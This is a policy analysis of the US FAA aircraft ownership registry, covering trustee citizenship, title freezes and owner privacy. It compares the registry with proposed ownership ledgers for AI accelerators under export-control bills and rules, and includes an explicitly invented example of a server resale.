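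Gilchrist's firm expected to finish the re-registrations within a few weeks, and in February he praised the FAA for its quick responses. Valiair had hired the firm, so Gilchrist had a reason to stress the progress. But an owner wrote in the forum thread on 22 May that his aircraft had been grounded for three months, and that SACI had then sent him a renewal invoice and dissolved his trust when he challenged it. He was taking legal action against SACI and its new owners and looking for others to join him.

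That is one unverified account, and it doesn't show how many owners waited as long. Neither the FAA nor Valiair seems to have published a final count of the aircraft that returned to the register. SACI's challenge appears to have ended without a ruling, probably because the sale removed most of the reason for it. It therefore remains unclear whether a trustee can run its trusts from abroad and still count as a US citizen.

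### Checking the trustee

After the groundings, NBAA and McCreary urged owners to vet a trustee before signing and keep checking afterwards. NBAA says prospective clients should be able to see the information showing a trustee's citizenship. The advice is sensible, but a client who asks about control will mostly get the trustee's own answer. Even the FAA, which can demand documents and had dealt with SACI for two decades, did not reach its finding until 2026.

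The FAA is better placed to check who owns and runs the trustee companies, and it could cover many aircraft with little work. In the inspector general's figures from 2013 and 2014, the five largest trustees held 5,379 of roughly 10,300 trust registrations, so an annual review of those five companies would have covered about half of the aircraft in trusts.

The concentration has probably grown since SACI was sold to Valiair, which was already trustee for more than 400 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *US's Valiair Trust acquires SACI after FAA grounding action*. If all of SACI's clients had stayed, Valiair would now hold about 1,200 aircraft, and a fault in its citizenship would ground about 50% more aircraft than SACI's did.

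### The freeze on Aircraft Guaranty's titles

The government used a narrower measure against Aircraft Guaranty Corporation, the trustee whose owner went to prison for helping drug traffickers. After her arrest in 2020, the FAA froze title transfers at the Justice Department's direction, according to Wynbrandt's *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Guilty of Drug Trafficking*. The freeze covered more than four dozen aircraft, about one in twenty of those in the company's trusts.

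A freeze on transfers does not by itself ground an aircraft. It suited this case because prosecutors accused the trustee of transferring aircraft after drug seizures. An innocent client could presumably keep flying, but he could not sell his aircraft or move it to another trustee until the FAA lifted the freeze.

The FAA could not have used a freeze for SACI, because a freeze leaves the registration in force and the FAA had decided that SACI's registrations were invalid. Congress could allow a short grace period when only the trustee is at fault. Thirty days would have been enough for Valiair to buy SACI and for the first new certificates to arrive. But a trafficker's trustee could use the same thirty days to move aircraft out of reach, so the FAA would have to freeze transfers to unknown buyers during that time and be able to refuse the grace period when police object.

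## Public access to the records and owners' privacy

The FAA publishes its register, so Europe's aviation safety agency could list all 803 of Southern Aircraft Consultancy's aircraft the day after the FAA grounded them. Buyers, lenders and reporters rely on the same open records. But openness has limited what the FAA collects, because anything an owner files may become public. Since March 2025, private owners have been able to ask the FAA to hide their names and addresses.

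### What anyone can look up

Anyone can look up an aircraft's basic entry on the FAA's website. The entry includes the owner's name and address unless the owner has had them withheld. FAA websites receive over a million visits a month for reports and aircraft inquiries, according to the FAA's *Request for Comment To Withhold Certain Aircraft Registration Information From Public Dissemination* (2025).

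The documents behind an entry are harder to get. GAO found that anyone could read them, including trust agreements, but only by visiting the public documents room in Oklahoma City or requesting them from the FAA. Someone could therefore find a trustee's name online but would have to consult these documents to learn the trustor's name.

Title companies and registry lawyers search these files on behalf of buyers and lenders. The NBAA's *Ensuring Effective FAA Data Protections* (2026) puts the value of transactions in US-registered aircraft at $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

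Other users need an owner's name or address more than they need the documents. Manufacturers send safety information to owners, and accident investigators may need to find the owner of a wreck. AAAE (2025), an association of airport executives, told the FAA that airports want to identify an owner quickly after an incident. Reporters used the open register to find a thousand aircraft registered at one trust company's address.

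### Why the FAA did not collect identity numbers

In 1988, Congress tried to make the registry more useful to the police. An anti-drug law passed that year listed abuses such as registering aircraft to fictitious people and setting up companies to help with crimes. It directed the FAA to require a driver's licence number from each individual named in an application and a taxpayer number from each company or other entity.

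The FAA proposed a rule in March 1990 and received 373 comments, very few of them favourable. Most commenters thought the changes would burden law-abiding owners while criminals got round them. The agency postponed the rule to see whether better technology could achieve the same aims, then withdrew it in *Drug Enforcement Assistance* (2005).

The FAA's main objection to collecting driver's licence numbers was that its aircraft records were open to the public. If a number became part of an aircraft's record, the FAA would have to restrict access to that record, which would hurt the people who used it for safety, security or sales. Scanned papers did make this difficult, because hiding one number means editing the image or closing the file. But the FAA could have asked for the numbers on a separate sheet and kept that sheet out of the public file. By 2020 it was doing something similar for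 owners who used post office boxes, typing their physical addresses into a file outside its public dataset.

The FAA also argued that it would have to verify the numbers, which would require applicants to meet someone in person. In the same notice, it explained that pilots already had to show photo identification when they applied for a certificate. The comparison isn't exact, because pilots have to meet an examiner anyway, but the FAA clearly did not regard identity checks as impossible.

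Finally, the FAA said that the police no longer needed the numbers because they could get an aircraft's documents within minutes from a digital collection of over 25 million. It wrote that law enforcement organisations "have the resources and responsibility" to identify fictitious owners. Faster access does little good if the document doesn't show which John Smith signed it, and the FAA's own agents were still complaining about this problem in 2020. Congress had also made the numbers compulsory in the 1988 law, so the FAA was declining to carry out its instruction.

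### Different access for different users

GAO acknowledged in 2020 that storing personal data carries risks and that applicants might find requests for it burdensome. But it thought the FAA's files could be both open and useful. FAA officials had told GAO that the new computer system would be able to show different records to different users. GAO suggested that the FAA start by collecting each applicant's name, date of birth, physical address, and driver's or pilot's licence.

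With tiered access, the public might see only the N-number of a farmer's Cessna and his name. A title company could also read the bill of sale and any loan agreement, and a federal agent could also see his date of birth and licence number. Someone would have to decide who qualifies for each tier, and a central store of licence numbers would attract thieves. But tiered access answers the FAA's main objection from 2005, because the agency could collect licence numbers without closing the rest of the file to the public.

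### The 2024 privacy provision

Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets owners hide previously public details, but it does not require the FAA to collect anything new. Corporate Jet Investor's *The Great Oklahoma Registry Massacre*, an opinion piece, traces the change to lobbying after a student, Jack Sweeney, published the movements of jets belonging to Elon Musk and Taylor Swift. The War Zone's *Congress Has Made Fully Obscuring Aircraft Ownership Information A Reality* calls the provision's origins unclear.

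The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, lets an owner or operator ask the FAA to withhold the N-number and similar data for noncommercial flights from "broad dissemination or display". This part resembles a 2018 provision. The new part covers the registry itself and gave the FAA until 16 May 2026 to set up a procedure for withholding a private owner's personal details on request. Both parts exempt data that the FAA shares with government agencies under a contract or agreement, so police and accident investigators should be able to keep their access.

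On 28 March 2025, the FAA began accepting requests to keep aircraft ownership data from the public. According to the FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data*, the owner must personally sign and upload a request that identifies the aircraft, and can reverse the decision with another signed request. An aircraft is ineligible if it belongs to a government, carries the public for hire or is advertised for hire. The farmer could therefore hide his name. The surgeon's company, Lakeshore Air, probably could not, because a charter company flies its jet for paying customers.

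It is less clear whether other companies can hide their names. The statute defines personal information as an individual's addresses and telephone number, plus the owner's name "if the owner or operator is an individual". The FAA's 2025 request for comment omits this limit and refers to the names and addresses of registered owners. Under that wording, a company or trustee could also have its name withheld from the website.

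The phrase "broad dissemination" is also open to argument. Sweeney, in *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy*, contends that answering a freedom-of-information request is not broad dissemination, so people could still obtain the names that way. But the section applies despite any other law, and it cites section 552(b)(3) of title 5, part of the Freedom of Information Act. That gives the FAA some basis for refusing such requests.

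### The risk to buyers and lenders

Title companies have the most to lose if the FAA hides more owners' names. Clay Healey, who owns AIC Title, compares buying an aircraft without knowing the registered owner to buying a house without checking the title. He told Corporate Jet Investor that hiding names would help fraudsters and prevent people working on a sale from checking who their customers are. Sixteen Oklahoma firms filed joint comments with the FAA. Carey's *Privacy Push Threatens Deals, Lawyers Warn* reports that registry lawyers gave a warning similar to Healey's at a conference in Miami.

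These firms make their money from searches, but the law on recording supports their argument. A recorded loan binds even a buyer who has never read the agreement, which is fair only if buyers can find and read it. If the farmer had an unpaid $80,000 loan against his Cessna and his neighbour could not search the file, the neighbour might buy the aircraft and only then discover a bank's claim on it.

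Hiding an aircraft owner's name can also make forgery harder, because a forger needs to know whose signature to copy. But a buyer who cannot see the name has no quick way to notice that the seller is not the registered owner.

As far as published accounts show, the current process has not cut off professional searchers. In spring 2025, firms licensed to use the public documents room could still see the information they needed to complete a sale "for the time being", according to Business Aviation Counsel's *New Privacy Protections for Aircraft Owners Issued by the Federal Aviation Administration*. In Corporate Jet Investor's *FAA implements new privacy protections for aircraft owners*, a lawyer asked whether that access would last and how quickly an owner could withdraw a privacy request before a sale.

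There have also been practical problems. The NBAA relays reports that some owners' information has disappeared from the registry entirely. In October 2024, before the withholding process began, the FAA restricted access to filings known as "Work in Progress" until the industry negotiated a solution. The name suggests that these were papers the FAA had received but not yet processed. If so, the restriction was serious, because a buyer's or lender's protection can date from the day of filing.

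### The case for hiding owners' details

AOPA, the NBAA, the Experimental Aircraft Association and Vertical Aviation International took the opposite position in a letter of 31 July 2026, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026). They asked the FAA to disclose only what the registry's purposes reasonably require, and argued that open data can endanger medical patients, government officials and other passengers.

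Their best argument is that owners must give the FAA their details, which now reveal much more than they once did. Since 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in certain airspace to broadcast their position, and flight-tracking websites publish the signals. A stranger who combines the tracking data with the register can learn where the farmer lives and that his Cessna is 300 miles away. AOPA says the FAA had assured it that the position data would be used only to improve safety.

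The groups also cite the Privacy Act of 1974, which they read as limiting the government to uses compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information. They object to billing, among other uses. In AOPA's report on the letter, an AOPA official said that access for almost any purpose, "including airport fee collection, just crosses the line".

This argument is stronger against airport billing than against title searches. The letter lists establishing ownership and recording security interests among the registry's purposes, and a title search serves both. The groups overstate their case when they say the registry was not created for other uses, because in 1988 Congress ordered changes to make it serve drug investigators as well as buyers and sellers.

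The NBAA's position is more moderate than the letter suggests. It has proposed a model based on motor vehicle records, for which it says the transportation department lists 14 legitimate uses, including insurance and research. Under that model, an insurer could obtain a driver's details, but a stranger with a licence plate number could not. A similar rule for aircraft could give lenders and title companies access while keeping the farmer's address from casual searchers. AOPA's 2025 comments proposed a stricter rule, which would have required the owner's permission to release details to anyone except federal regulators, law enforcement and organisations providing safety-related or requested services.

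### Where the rulemaking stands

In April 2025 the FAA asked whether it should hide all private owners' details by default. It later extended the comment period to early June. The NBAA reported more than 200 comments, AIN's *Privacy NPRM Raises Privacy and Compliance Concerns* (2025) reported more than 300, and NAFA's *Flying Private* reported more than 600. The FAA's notice contains only questions and a list of the data the agency might remove, although AIN calls it a proposed rule.

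No proposed rule appears to have followed the request for comment. An undated docket list, frtracker.app's *2 Federal Register documents in this docket*, shows only that request and its extension. *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the FAA had been considering broader withholding. The FAA's instructions, updated on 28 August 2026, still require owners to request withholding individually.

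### What the government knows and what the public sees

The table separates what the FAA holds from what the public can find, because people on both sides often assume that if an owner's name is hidden from the public, nobody has it.

| Information | Does the FAA have it? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address of an individual owner | Yes | On the website, unless the owner has asked to hide them |
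| Name of a trustor | Usually, in the trust agreement | In Oklahoma City or on request |
| Owner's date of birth or driver's licence number | Generally not | No |
| Person behind several layers of companies | Often not | No |

Section 803 changes the public's access to the first row. The FAA still knows who the farmer is, and investigators learn nothing new about a trafficker behind three companies. By contrast, the Treasury's August 2026 decision to stop collecting information on the owners of domestic companies, which Ryan also reported, reduced what the government itself knows.

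More privacy could help the FAA collect better data, because owners may object less to giving a licence number if only officials can see it. But section 803's definition of personal information does not include licence numbers or dates of birth, so the FAA would need another legal basis for withholding them from the public.

If the FAA withheld every registered owner's name and address by default, outsiders might no longer be able to check its work. The reporters who found the trust company's thousand aircraft used information that the FAA already had. With names and addresses withheld, only the FAA could count the aircraft at one address. Following the statute's narrower definition would avoid much of this loss. The farmer could hide his name and home address, while the names of companies and trustees would stay public.

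## How AI accelerators differ from aircraft as things to register

As of December 2026, no US law appears to require the owner of an AI accelerator to register it or report its domestic sale. The rules in force are export controls, which depend on where a chip is going and who will use it. Congress is close to passing a bill that would let the government keep a record of exported chips, but the record would not have to include the owner. The aircraft registry, by contrast, records the owner but usually not the operator or the aircraft's location.

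### Proposals for recording chips

*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, an online post that asks readers for precedents, describes the strictest version of the idea. Regulators would require accurate, real-time declarations of who possesses each uniquely numbered chip, and would penalise undeclared transfers. The post lists comparable systems for nuclear material, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate. It omits aircraft, but a commenter suggested them, along with ship hulls.

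Convergence Analysis, a research group, described a more practical scheme before the 2024 election. Chipmakers would register their high-end chips, and companies would report later transfers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. The group mainly wanted to help enforce export controls on China, but it also saw the register as a basis for later AI rules, such as limits on an organisation's computing power.

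The group looked for precedents in US arms-export rules and in the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. It found no precedent for requiring two foreign organisations to tell the US government about a transfer between them. The aircraft registry isn't such a precedent for chips in general, because its rules cover only aircraft that carry an N-number.

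The bills in Congress start with a chip's location. Senator Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been the target of tampering. The bill also said Commerce "may" keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user.

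Huizenga's later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept that optional record but widened the group of people who would have to supply information for it. The group includes anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution, physical security or export of a covered chip going abroad. Neither text mentions aircraft or specifies which identifier the record should use.

| Question | US aircraft registry | Record in the June 2026 text |
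|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Name and address of the registered owner | Commerce may check, but the record need not say |
| Who uses it? | No entry for the operator | Current end user |
| Where is it? | No entry for its location | Location |
| Does it cover items inside the United States? | Yes | No |
| Must the government keep it? | Yes | No |

A chip record of this kind would help an inspector more than the FAA's would, because it would show which building to visit. But if a data centre sold its chips and the new owner left them running in the same racks for the same customer, the record might not show the sale.

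### The law in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). By November the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

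Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is very likely to become law, but it has not yet done so. Eastland says the final measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, which fits the June text, though the details may differ. If the June deadlines survive, Commerce will have one year from enactment to finish the rule, so the requirement would probably begin in late 2027.

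A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would require licences to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a version that would let Congress block a licence. The act would give the government more control over sales but would not create a register of owners.

The main new rule already in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It has two parts that matter for a ledger:

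- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- An exporter also needs a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exporter or other party making the transfer must then file reports.

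The limit in the data centre rule is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A data centre would reach the limit with roughly 760 of them.

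The rule also requires exporters to obtain and keep information on whether a foreign data centre's customers have direct or indirect owners in the restricted countries. The FAA still doesn't ask most aircraft owners a comparable question. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. But the information stays in the exporters' files, so an investigator has to know which exporter to ask.

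The FAA requires a new application when title to an aircraft changes hands. Under the November export rule, a data centre may need new permission when it starts to serve a different customer, even if the same company still owns every chip.

### What critics object to

Chip makers have mostly objected to tracking devices. An industry group that includes Nvidia said tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that tracking mechanisms could give attackers new ways into American chips.

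The June text partly addresses these objections. It allows on-site audits, inventories and periodic attestations from some companies in place of electronic location checks. It expressly does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a physical change to the hardware for location checks, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips not covered by the law had become common enough.

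Nvidia weakened the claim that tracking might not be feasible when it announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and helps establish which chips are where. This shows that honest customers can run such a system, but not how well it works against a customer who wants to deceive it.

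A ledger of owners would not need any of these devices, just as the FAA keeps its register without tracking aircraft. The objections to a worldwide ledger are more political. Convergence Analysis expected allied governments to see compulsory reporting by foreign companies as American overreach and surveillance. It also warned that BIS was severely short of money and might be unable to enforce the scheme. The FAA's $5 fee has left it with a similar problem.

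### The transfers a ledger would have to catch

In November 2025, the Justice Department accused a group of smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If the charges are right, a ledger might have shown an ordinary sale to a buyer in Malaysia. It would also have needed to record the onward transfer to China, which neither party would have wanted to report.

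A ledger would rely on server makers for many of its entries, and a dishonest insider could approve a false one before any outsider saw it. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. These charges are allegations.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, are harder to fit into a ledger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports claims that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send them.

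An accurate ledger would have shown a transfer if Megaspeed had shipped chips to China, but it would not have shown Chinese customers using the chips over the internet while Megaspeed still owned them. Many companies have done business this way. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent them in neighbouring countries. BIS now says that its rules have prohibited much of this since 2023, a claim the article mocks as a retroactive ban.

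### Aircraft and accelerators compared

The table compares the two as things to register. The figures for chips are rougher, partly because nobody keeps an official list.

| Feature | Aircraft | AI accelerators | Effect on a chip ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 300,000 on the US register | Millions | Harder |
| New units | About 3,400 a year in the FAA's 2010 forecast | Millions a year | Harder, though makers can report in bulk |
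| Price | $350,000 to $900,000 for the old aircraft traffickers buy | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Harder to justify a separate examination of each one |
| Size | Needs a hangar or parking space | One person can carry several | Harder |
| Service life | Often decades | Companies commonly write servers off over five or six years | Easier, because old entries matter for less time |
| Identifier | Painted N-number and a serial number | Serial number, and a cryptographic identity on newer chips | Easier if an inspector can question the chip |
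| Makers | Many, including people who build aircraft at home | Two or three sell almost all of them | Easier |
| Owners | Individuals hold nearly half of registrations | Large companies buy in bulk | Easier |
| Use by others | Leases and charters | Remote rental to many customers at once | Harder |
| Checks during use | Inspectors can see the N-number and ask for the certificate | Few outsiders enter the building | Harder |

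An AI accelerator ledger would be much larger than the aircraft registry. Lau and colleagues report from Commerce Department licensing records that, by 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. A register of those chips alone would be three times the size of the FAA's. None of them had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China.

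Yearly sales are also in the millions. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped about six million Blackwell GPUs in roughly a year of production. Nvidia was counting two GPUs in each package, so it had shipped about three million packages. Whoever writes a ledger's rules would have to decide early whether one entry means a piece of silicon, a package, a server or a whole rack.

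The number of filings could still be manageable. The FAA received 74,431 registration applications in fiscal 2024, most presumably for one aircraft. Commerce approved about twice that many chips for Tencent alone, but one filing with a spreadsheet of serial numbers could cover a delivery of that size. Tencent and Alibaba together accounted for 225,000 of the approved chips, about a quarter of the total.

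The greatest advantage in registering AI accelerators is that few companies make them. Convergence Analysis put the combined share of Nvidia and AMD at more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. If these two reported every chip at manufacture, nearly all entries would start out accurate, without relying on each buyer to register. But some technology companies design accelerators for their own data centres and rent out access without selling the chips. Registration would have to begin at manufacture, because a ledger that started with the first sale would miss these chips.

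Large buyers also make sampling worthwhile. Random checks would find very few of the aircraft that traffickers use, but chips seem to disappear in larger groups. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports, citing a senator's office, that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each made transactions of more than $100 million. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips.

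Suppose a data centre has 3,300 chips in the ledger and has secretly sold a tenth of them. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector must choose the numbers, give little notice, and check each chip's identity, because a simple count could include empty servers or cheaper chips put in place of the missing ones.

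### Servers, spare parts and repairs

Most accelerators reach their users inside servers, often after passing through a server maker and a reseller. Registering each server, which may contain eight accelerators, would be simpler than registering each accelerator. The price of each registered item would then be closer to that of an old aircraft, and the ledger would have far fewer entries.

The FAA registers the airframe, so an owner can replace an engine without changing the registration. This causes little trouble because the airframe is still the thing that flies. In an AI server, the accelerators are the parts that matter to export control officials. If a ledger registered only the server, an owner could remove and sell all eight accelerators while the server remained correctly registered.

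Registering each accelerator avoids this problem but creates more paperwork. A technician who replaces a faulty chip would have to report both the chip removed and the chip installed. At an illustrative replacement rate of 5 percent a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 5,000 replacements and 10,000 changes to record. The faulty chips would still need entries until they were destroyed, because a repair shop might fix some of them. The June text mentions this risk. A company that relies on its own attestations would have to keep secure control of the chips' repair and disposal as well as their operation.

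A chip with its own electronic identity would make repairs easier to track. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software can cryptographically confirm that components of the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations are authentic. The software also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but without that check, so an inspector may have to rely more on a printed label or on what the server reports about itself. The newer chips are an improvement on aircraft, whose identity someone could copy with only paint.

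Accelerators have shorter useful lives than aircraft, which affects how often their registrations should be renewed. One aircraft in the drug cases was a 1978 Cessna, old enough to have had several owners. An accelerator bought today may be nearly worthless to its first owner in six years. If the ledger copied the FAA's seven-year renewal period, many chips would be out of service before anyone had to confirm who owned them.

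### What would make an owner register

Aircraft owners register mainly because they can't lawfully fly otherwise, but an unregistered accelerator would run as well as a registered one. An accelerator doesn't cross borders once it is in place, and the people who rent its computing power may never know which building it is in. Commerce could fine an owner it can reach, but it could not disable the chip without some form of remote control, which the June text does not direct Commerce to require.

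The best substitute may be the owner's need for more chips. Convergence Analysis suggested cutting off American supplies, including future AI chips, to organisations that fail to report. That would worry a cloud company that expects to buy the next generation, but not a shell company set up only to buy one shipment and pass it on.

Nvidia is already using its position as a supplier in this way. It says it will inspect customers' sites after delivery and require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes as free. But it has not published penalties for customers who refuse. Coverage is also small so far, since 100,000 GPUs is only about 3 percent of one year's output, even if that output was as low as three million.

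Software signals can also be hard for inspectors to interpret. An aircraft without a valid N-number is plainly in violation, but a chip that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or smuggled to China. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were silent at any given time for innocent reasons (an illustrative rate), inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. The June text gives companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure, which is fair to honest owners but also gives smugglers more time.

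Informants may be more useful than inspectors in a closed building. The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information. A technician who saw 500 servers leave at night would then have a financial reason to report it, and a ledger would help BIS check the report.

### Loans secured on chips

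Lenders help keep aircraft records complete, and they also lend against accelerators. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral.

In the United States, a lender normally protects a loan like this under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that the states have adopted. The lender files a short public notice, called a financing statement, usually in the state where the borrowing company was formed. The notice names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral, which can be described simply as "all assets". It generally lasts five years unless the lender extends it.

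These notices are indexed by the borrower's name. A lender can search them to see whether a company has already pledged its equipment, but nobody can search by a chip's serial number to find the loans against it. A notice does not have to list the chips' serial numbers or locations, and it does not prove that the borrower owns them.

Lenders file notice of their claims under the borrower's name, so someone who buys used chips from a later owner can miss the notice. Suppose a cloud company in Delaware borrows against 1,000 accelerators and then sells 200 of them to a broker without the bank's permission. The broker sells them to a university, which searches for notices under the broker's name and finds nothing because the bank filed under the cloud company's name. The bank's claim can still apply to the chips, so the bank may be able to take them back.

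A ledger that listed loans by serial number would prevent this. The university could look up the 200 chips before paying, and the bank could see that somebody was trying to sell them. Honest buyers and lenders would have their own reasons to keep the entries up to date, as they do with aircraft. But they would rely on the ledger only if Congress gave its entries legal effect against third parties, as it did for documents that the FAA records. If the ledger were only a list for export officials, a bank would keep filing its notice in Delaware and might ignore the ledger.

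Even with that change, lenders would cover only part of the market. The largest technology companies can buy chips with profits or borrow on their general credit, so there may be no bank with a claim on a particular server. This gap is tolerable because their size makes them easier to inspect. Foreign borrowers are a harder problem, because their countries' laws may decide where a lender must file. Smugglers who pay the full price in advance also have no lender to ask them for the paperwork.

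## A resale of AI servers traced through an aircraft-style ledger

This case is invented, including its names, dates and prices. Millbrook Cloud, an American company, sells 32 servers to Harrow Lane LLC on 1 March 2028. Each server contains eight accelerators, so the sale covers 256 chips, worth about $7.7 million at $30,000 each. Millbrook had bought the servers new a year earlier.

An intermediary formed Harrow Lane three weeks before the sale. The company holds the servers as trustee for a businessman abroad and keeps them in rented space at a data centre in Nevada. Its papers name a retired teacher in Ohio as its only member and manager, but the intermediary stole her identity and she has never heard of the company. Few real sales would have this many faults, but the example includes one for each safeguard to catch.

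### The sale under the aircraft rules

The ledger lists each accelerator by serial number, and one filing can cover all 256. Otherwise it copies the FAA's rules. Applicants certify their own facts, an examiner checks that the papers are complete, and owners renew every seven years. The citizenship test also applies, so the businessman uses a trust. The examiner takes 14 weeks, as in the Cessna example.

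| Date | What happens | Owner in the ledger | Actual title holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Millbrook sells the servers, and Harrow Lane files its papers | Millbrook, 256 chips | Harrow Lane, 256 |
| 7 June 2028 | The examiner approves the application | Harrow Lane, 256 | Harrow Lane, 256 |
| 12 September 2028 | Harrow Lane sells eight servers to a broker for cash, and nobody reports it | Harrow Lane, 256 | Harrow Lane, 192; the broker, 64 |
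| October 2028 | The broker sends six of the servers to a buyer abroad and sells two to an animation studio in Oregon | Harrow Lane, 256 | Harrow Lane, 192; the foreign buyer, 48; the studio, 16 |
| 15 January 2029 | The US government puts the businessman under sanctions | Harrow Lane, 256, with no warning | No change |
| 30 June 2035 | The registration expires unless Harrow Lane renews it | Harrow Lane, 256, if it renews | Unknown |

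The ledger wrongly names Millbrook for 14 weeks after the sale. This does little harm, since an investigator who phoned Millbrook in April would learn the buyer's name in minutes. The 7 June entry is the first that would seriously mislead an investigator. It names the correct title holder, but the address is a registered agent's office, and the only person in the company's papers is a teacher who knows nothing about it. The trust agreement, a scanned file, names a foreign company as trustor and not the businessman behind it.

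From 12 September the ledger also lists the wrong owner for a quarter of the chips. Unless somebody happens to notice, the error will remain until at least 2035.

### Checking who files and who benefits

An identity check at filing would probably stop the March application, as long as the ledger's staff contacted the teacher at an address that didn't come from the form. It might also have stopped the LLC that the FAA registered with a stolen name and "John Doe" as its members. Honest companies would have to prove who their officers are when they open an account, but not at each sale. At an illustrative $100 a person, the check would cost very little compared with a $7.7 million purchase, but a $5 fee would not cover it.

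Suppose the intermediary gets around the check by paying an American to act as manager. Her passport is genuine and she signs her own name, so the application goes through.

A beneficial-owner field would then require Harrow Lane to name the businessman. He is not yet under sanctions in March 2028, so he may well let Harrow Lane answer truthfully, and the June entry would lead an investigator to him. The best reason to collect the name at filing is that aircraft trustees often could not provide it when the Transportation Department's inspector general asked later. The main drawback for honest owners is lost privacy, which the ledger could limit by showing the field only to officials.

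Harrow Lane could still name the businessman's cousin instead, and the cousin would pass a passport check. The ledger would also omit four partners with exactly 25 percent each if it covered only people who own more than 25 percent, as GAO recommended for aircraft.

The ledger could also drop the citizenship test. The businessman could then register the servers in his own name, and honest foreign buyers would have much less reason to use a trust.

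### Aircraft registries that vet owners first

Several offshore aircraft registries check the owner before they register an aircraft, so they offer some evidence on whether such checks are practical. In the Cayman Islands, a company first files information on its ultimate beneficial owners and an overview of its business, according to Carey Olsen's *Temporary registration of aircraft in transition* (2024). The application moves to its second phase only when the civil aviation authority is satisfied. Corporate Jet Investor's *How safety as a priority creates value for aircraft owners* explains that the buyer of an aircraft already on the Cayman register goes through the same review.

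Guernsey's registry, 2-REG, asks companies for similar papers. Its *Summary Due Diligence* (2016) lists a certificate of incorporation, a description of their business and a document that identifies the beneficial owner.

Only qualified persons may hold a legal or beneficial interest in an Isle of Man aircraft, according to the Isle of Man Aircraft Registry's *Qualified Ownership*. Williams's *Isle of Man* explains that they include Commonwealth citizens and companies incorporated in the United States, China or Japan. The owner must also appoint an operator, whom the FAA's registry does not record. Under *The Air Navigation (Isle of Man) Order 2015* (2015), a registration became void as soon as an unqualified person gained an interest. The island replaced its registration rules in 2022 but kept the restriction on ownership.

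Mondaq's *Guide to Aircraft Registration and Finance in Bermuda* describes a similar restriction. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Form 105 Issue 5* says the authority confirms that the owner is qualified before the later steps begin.

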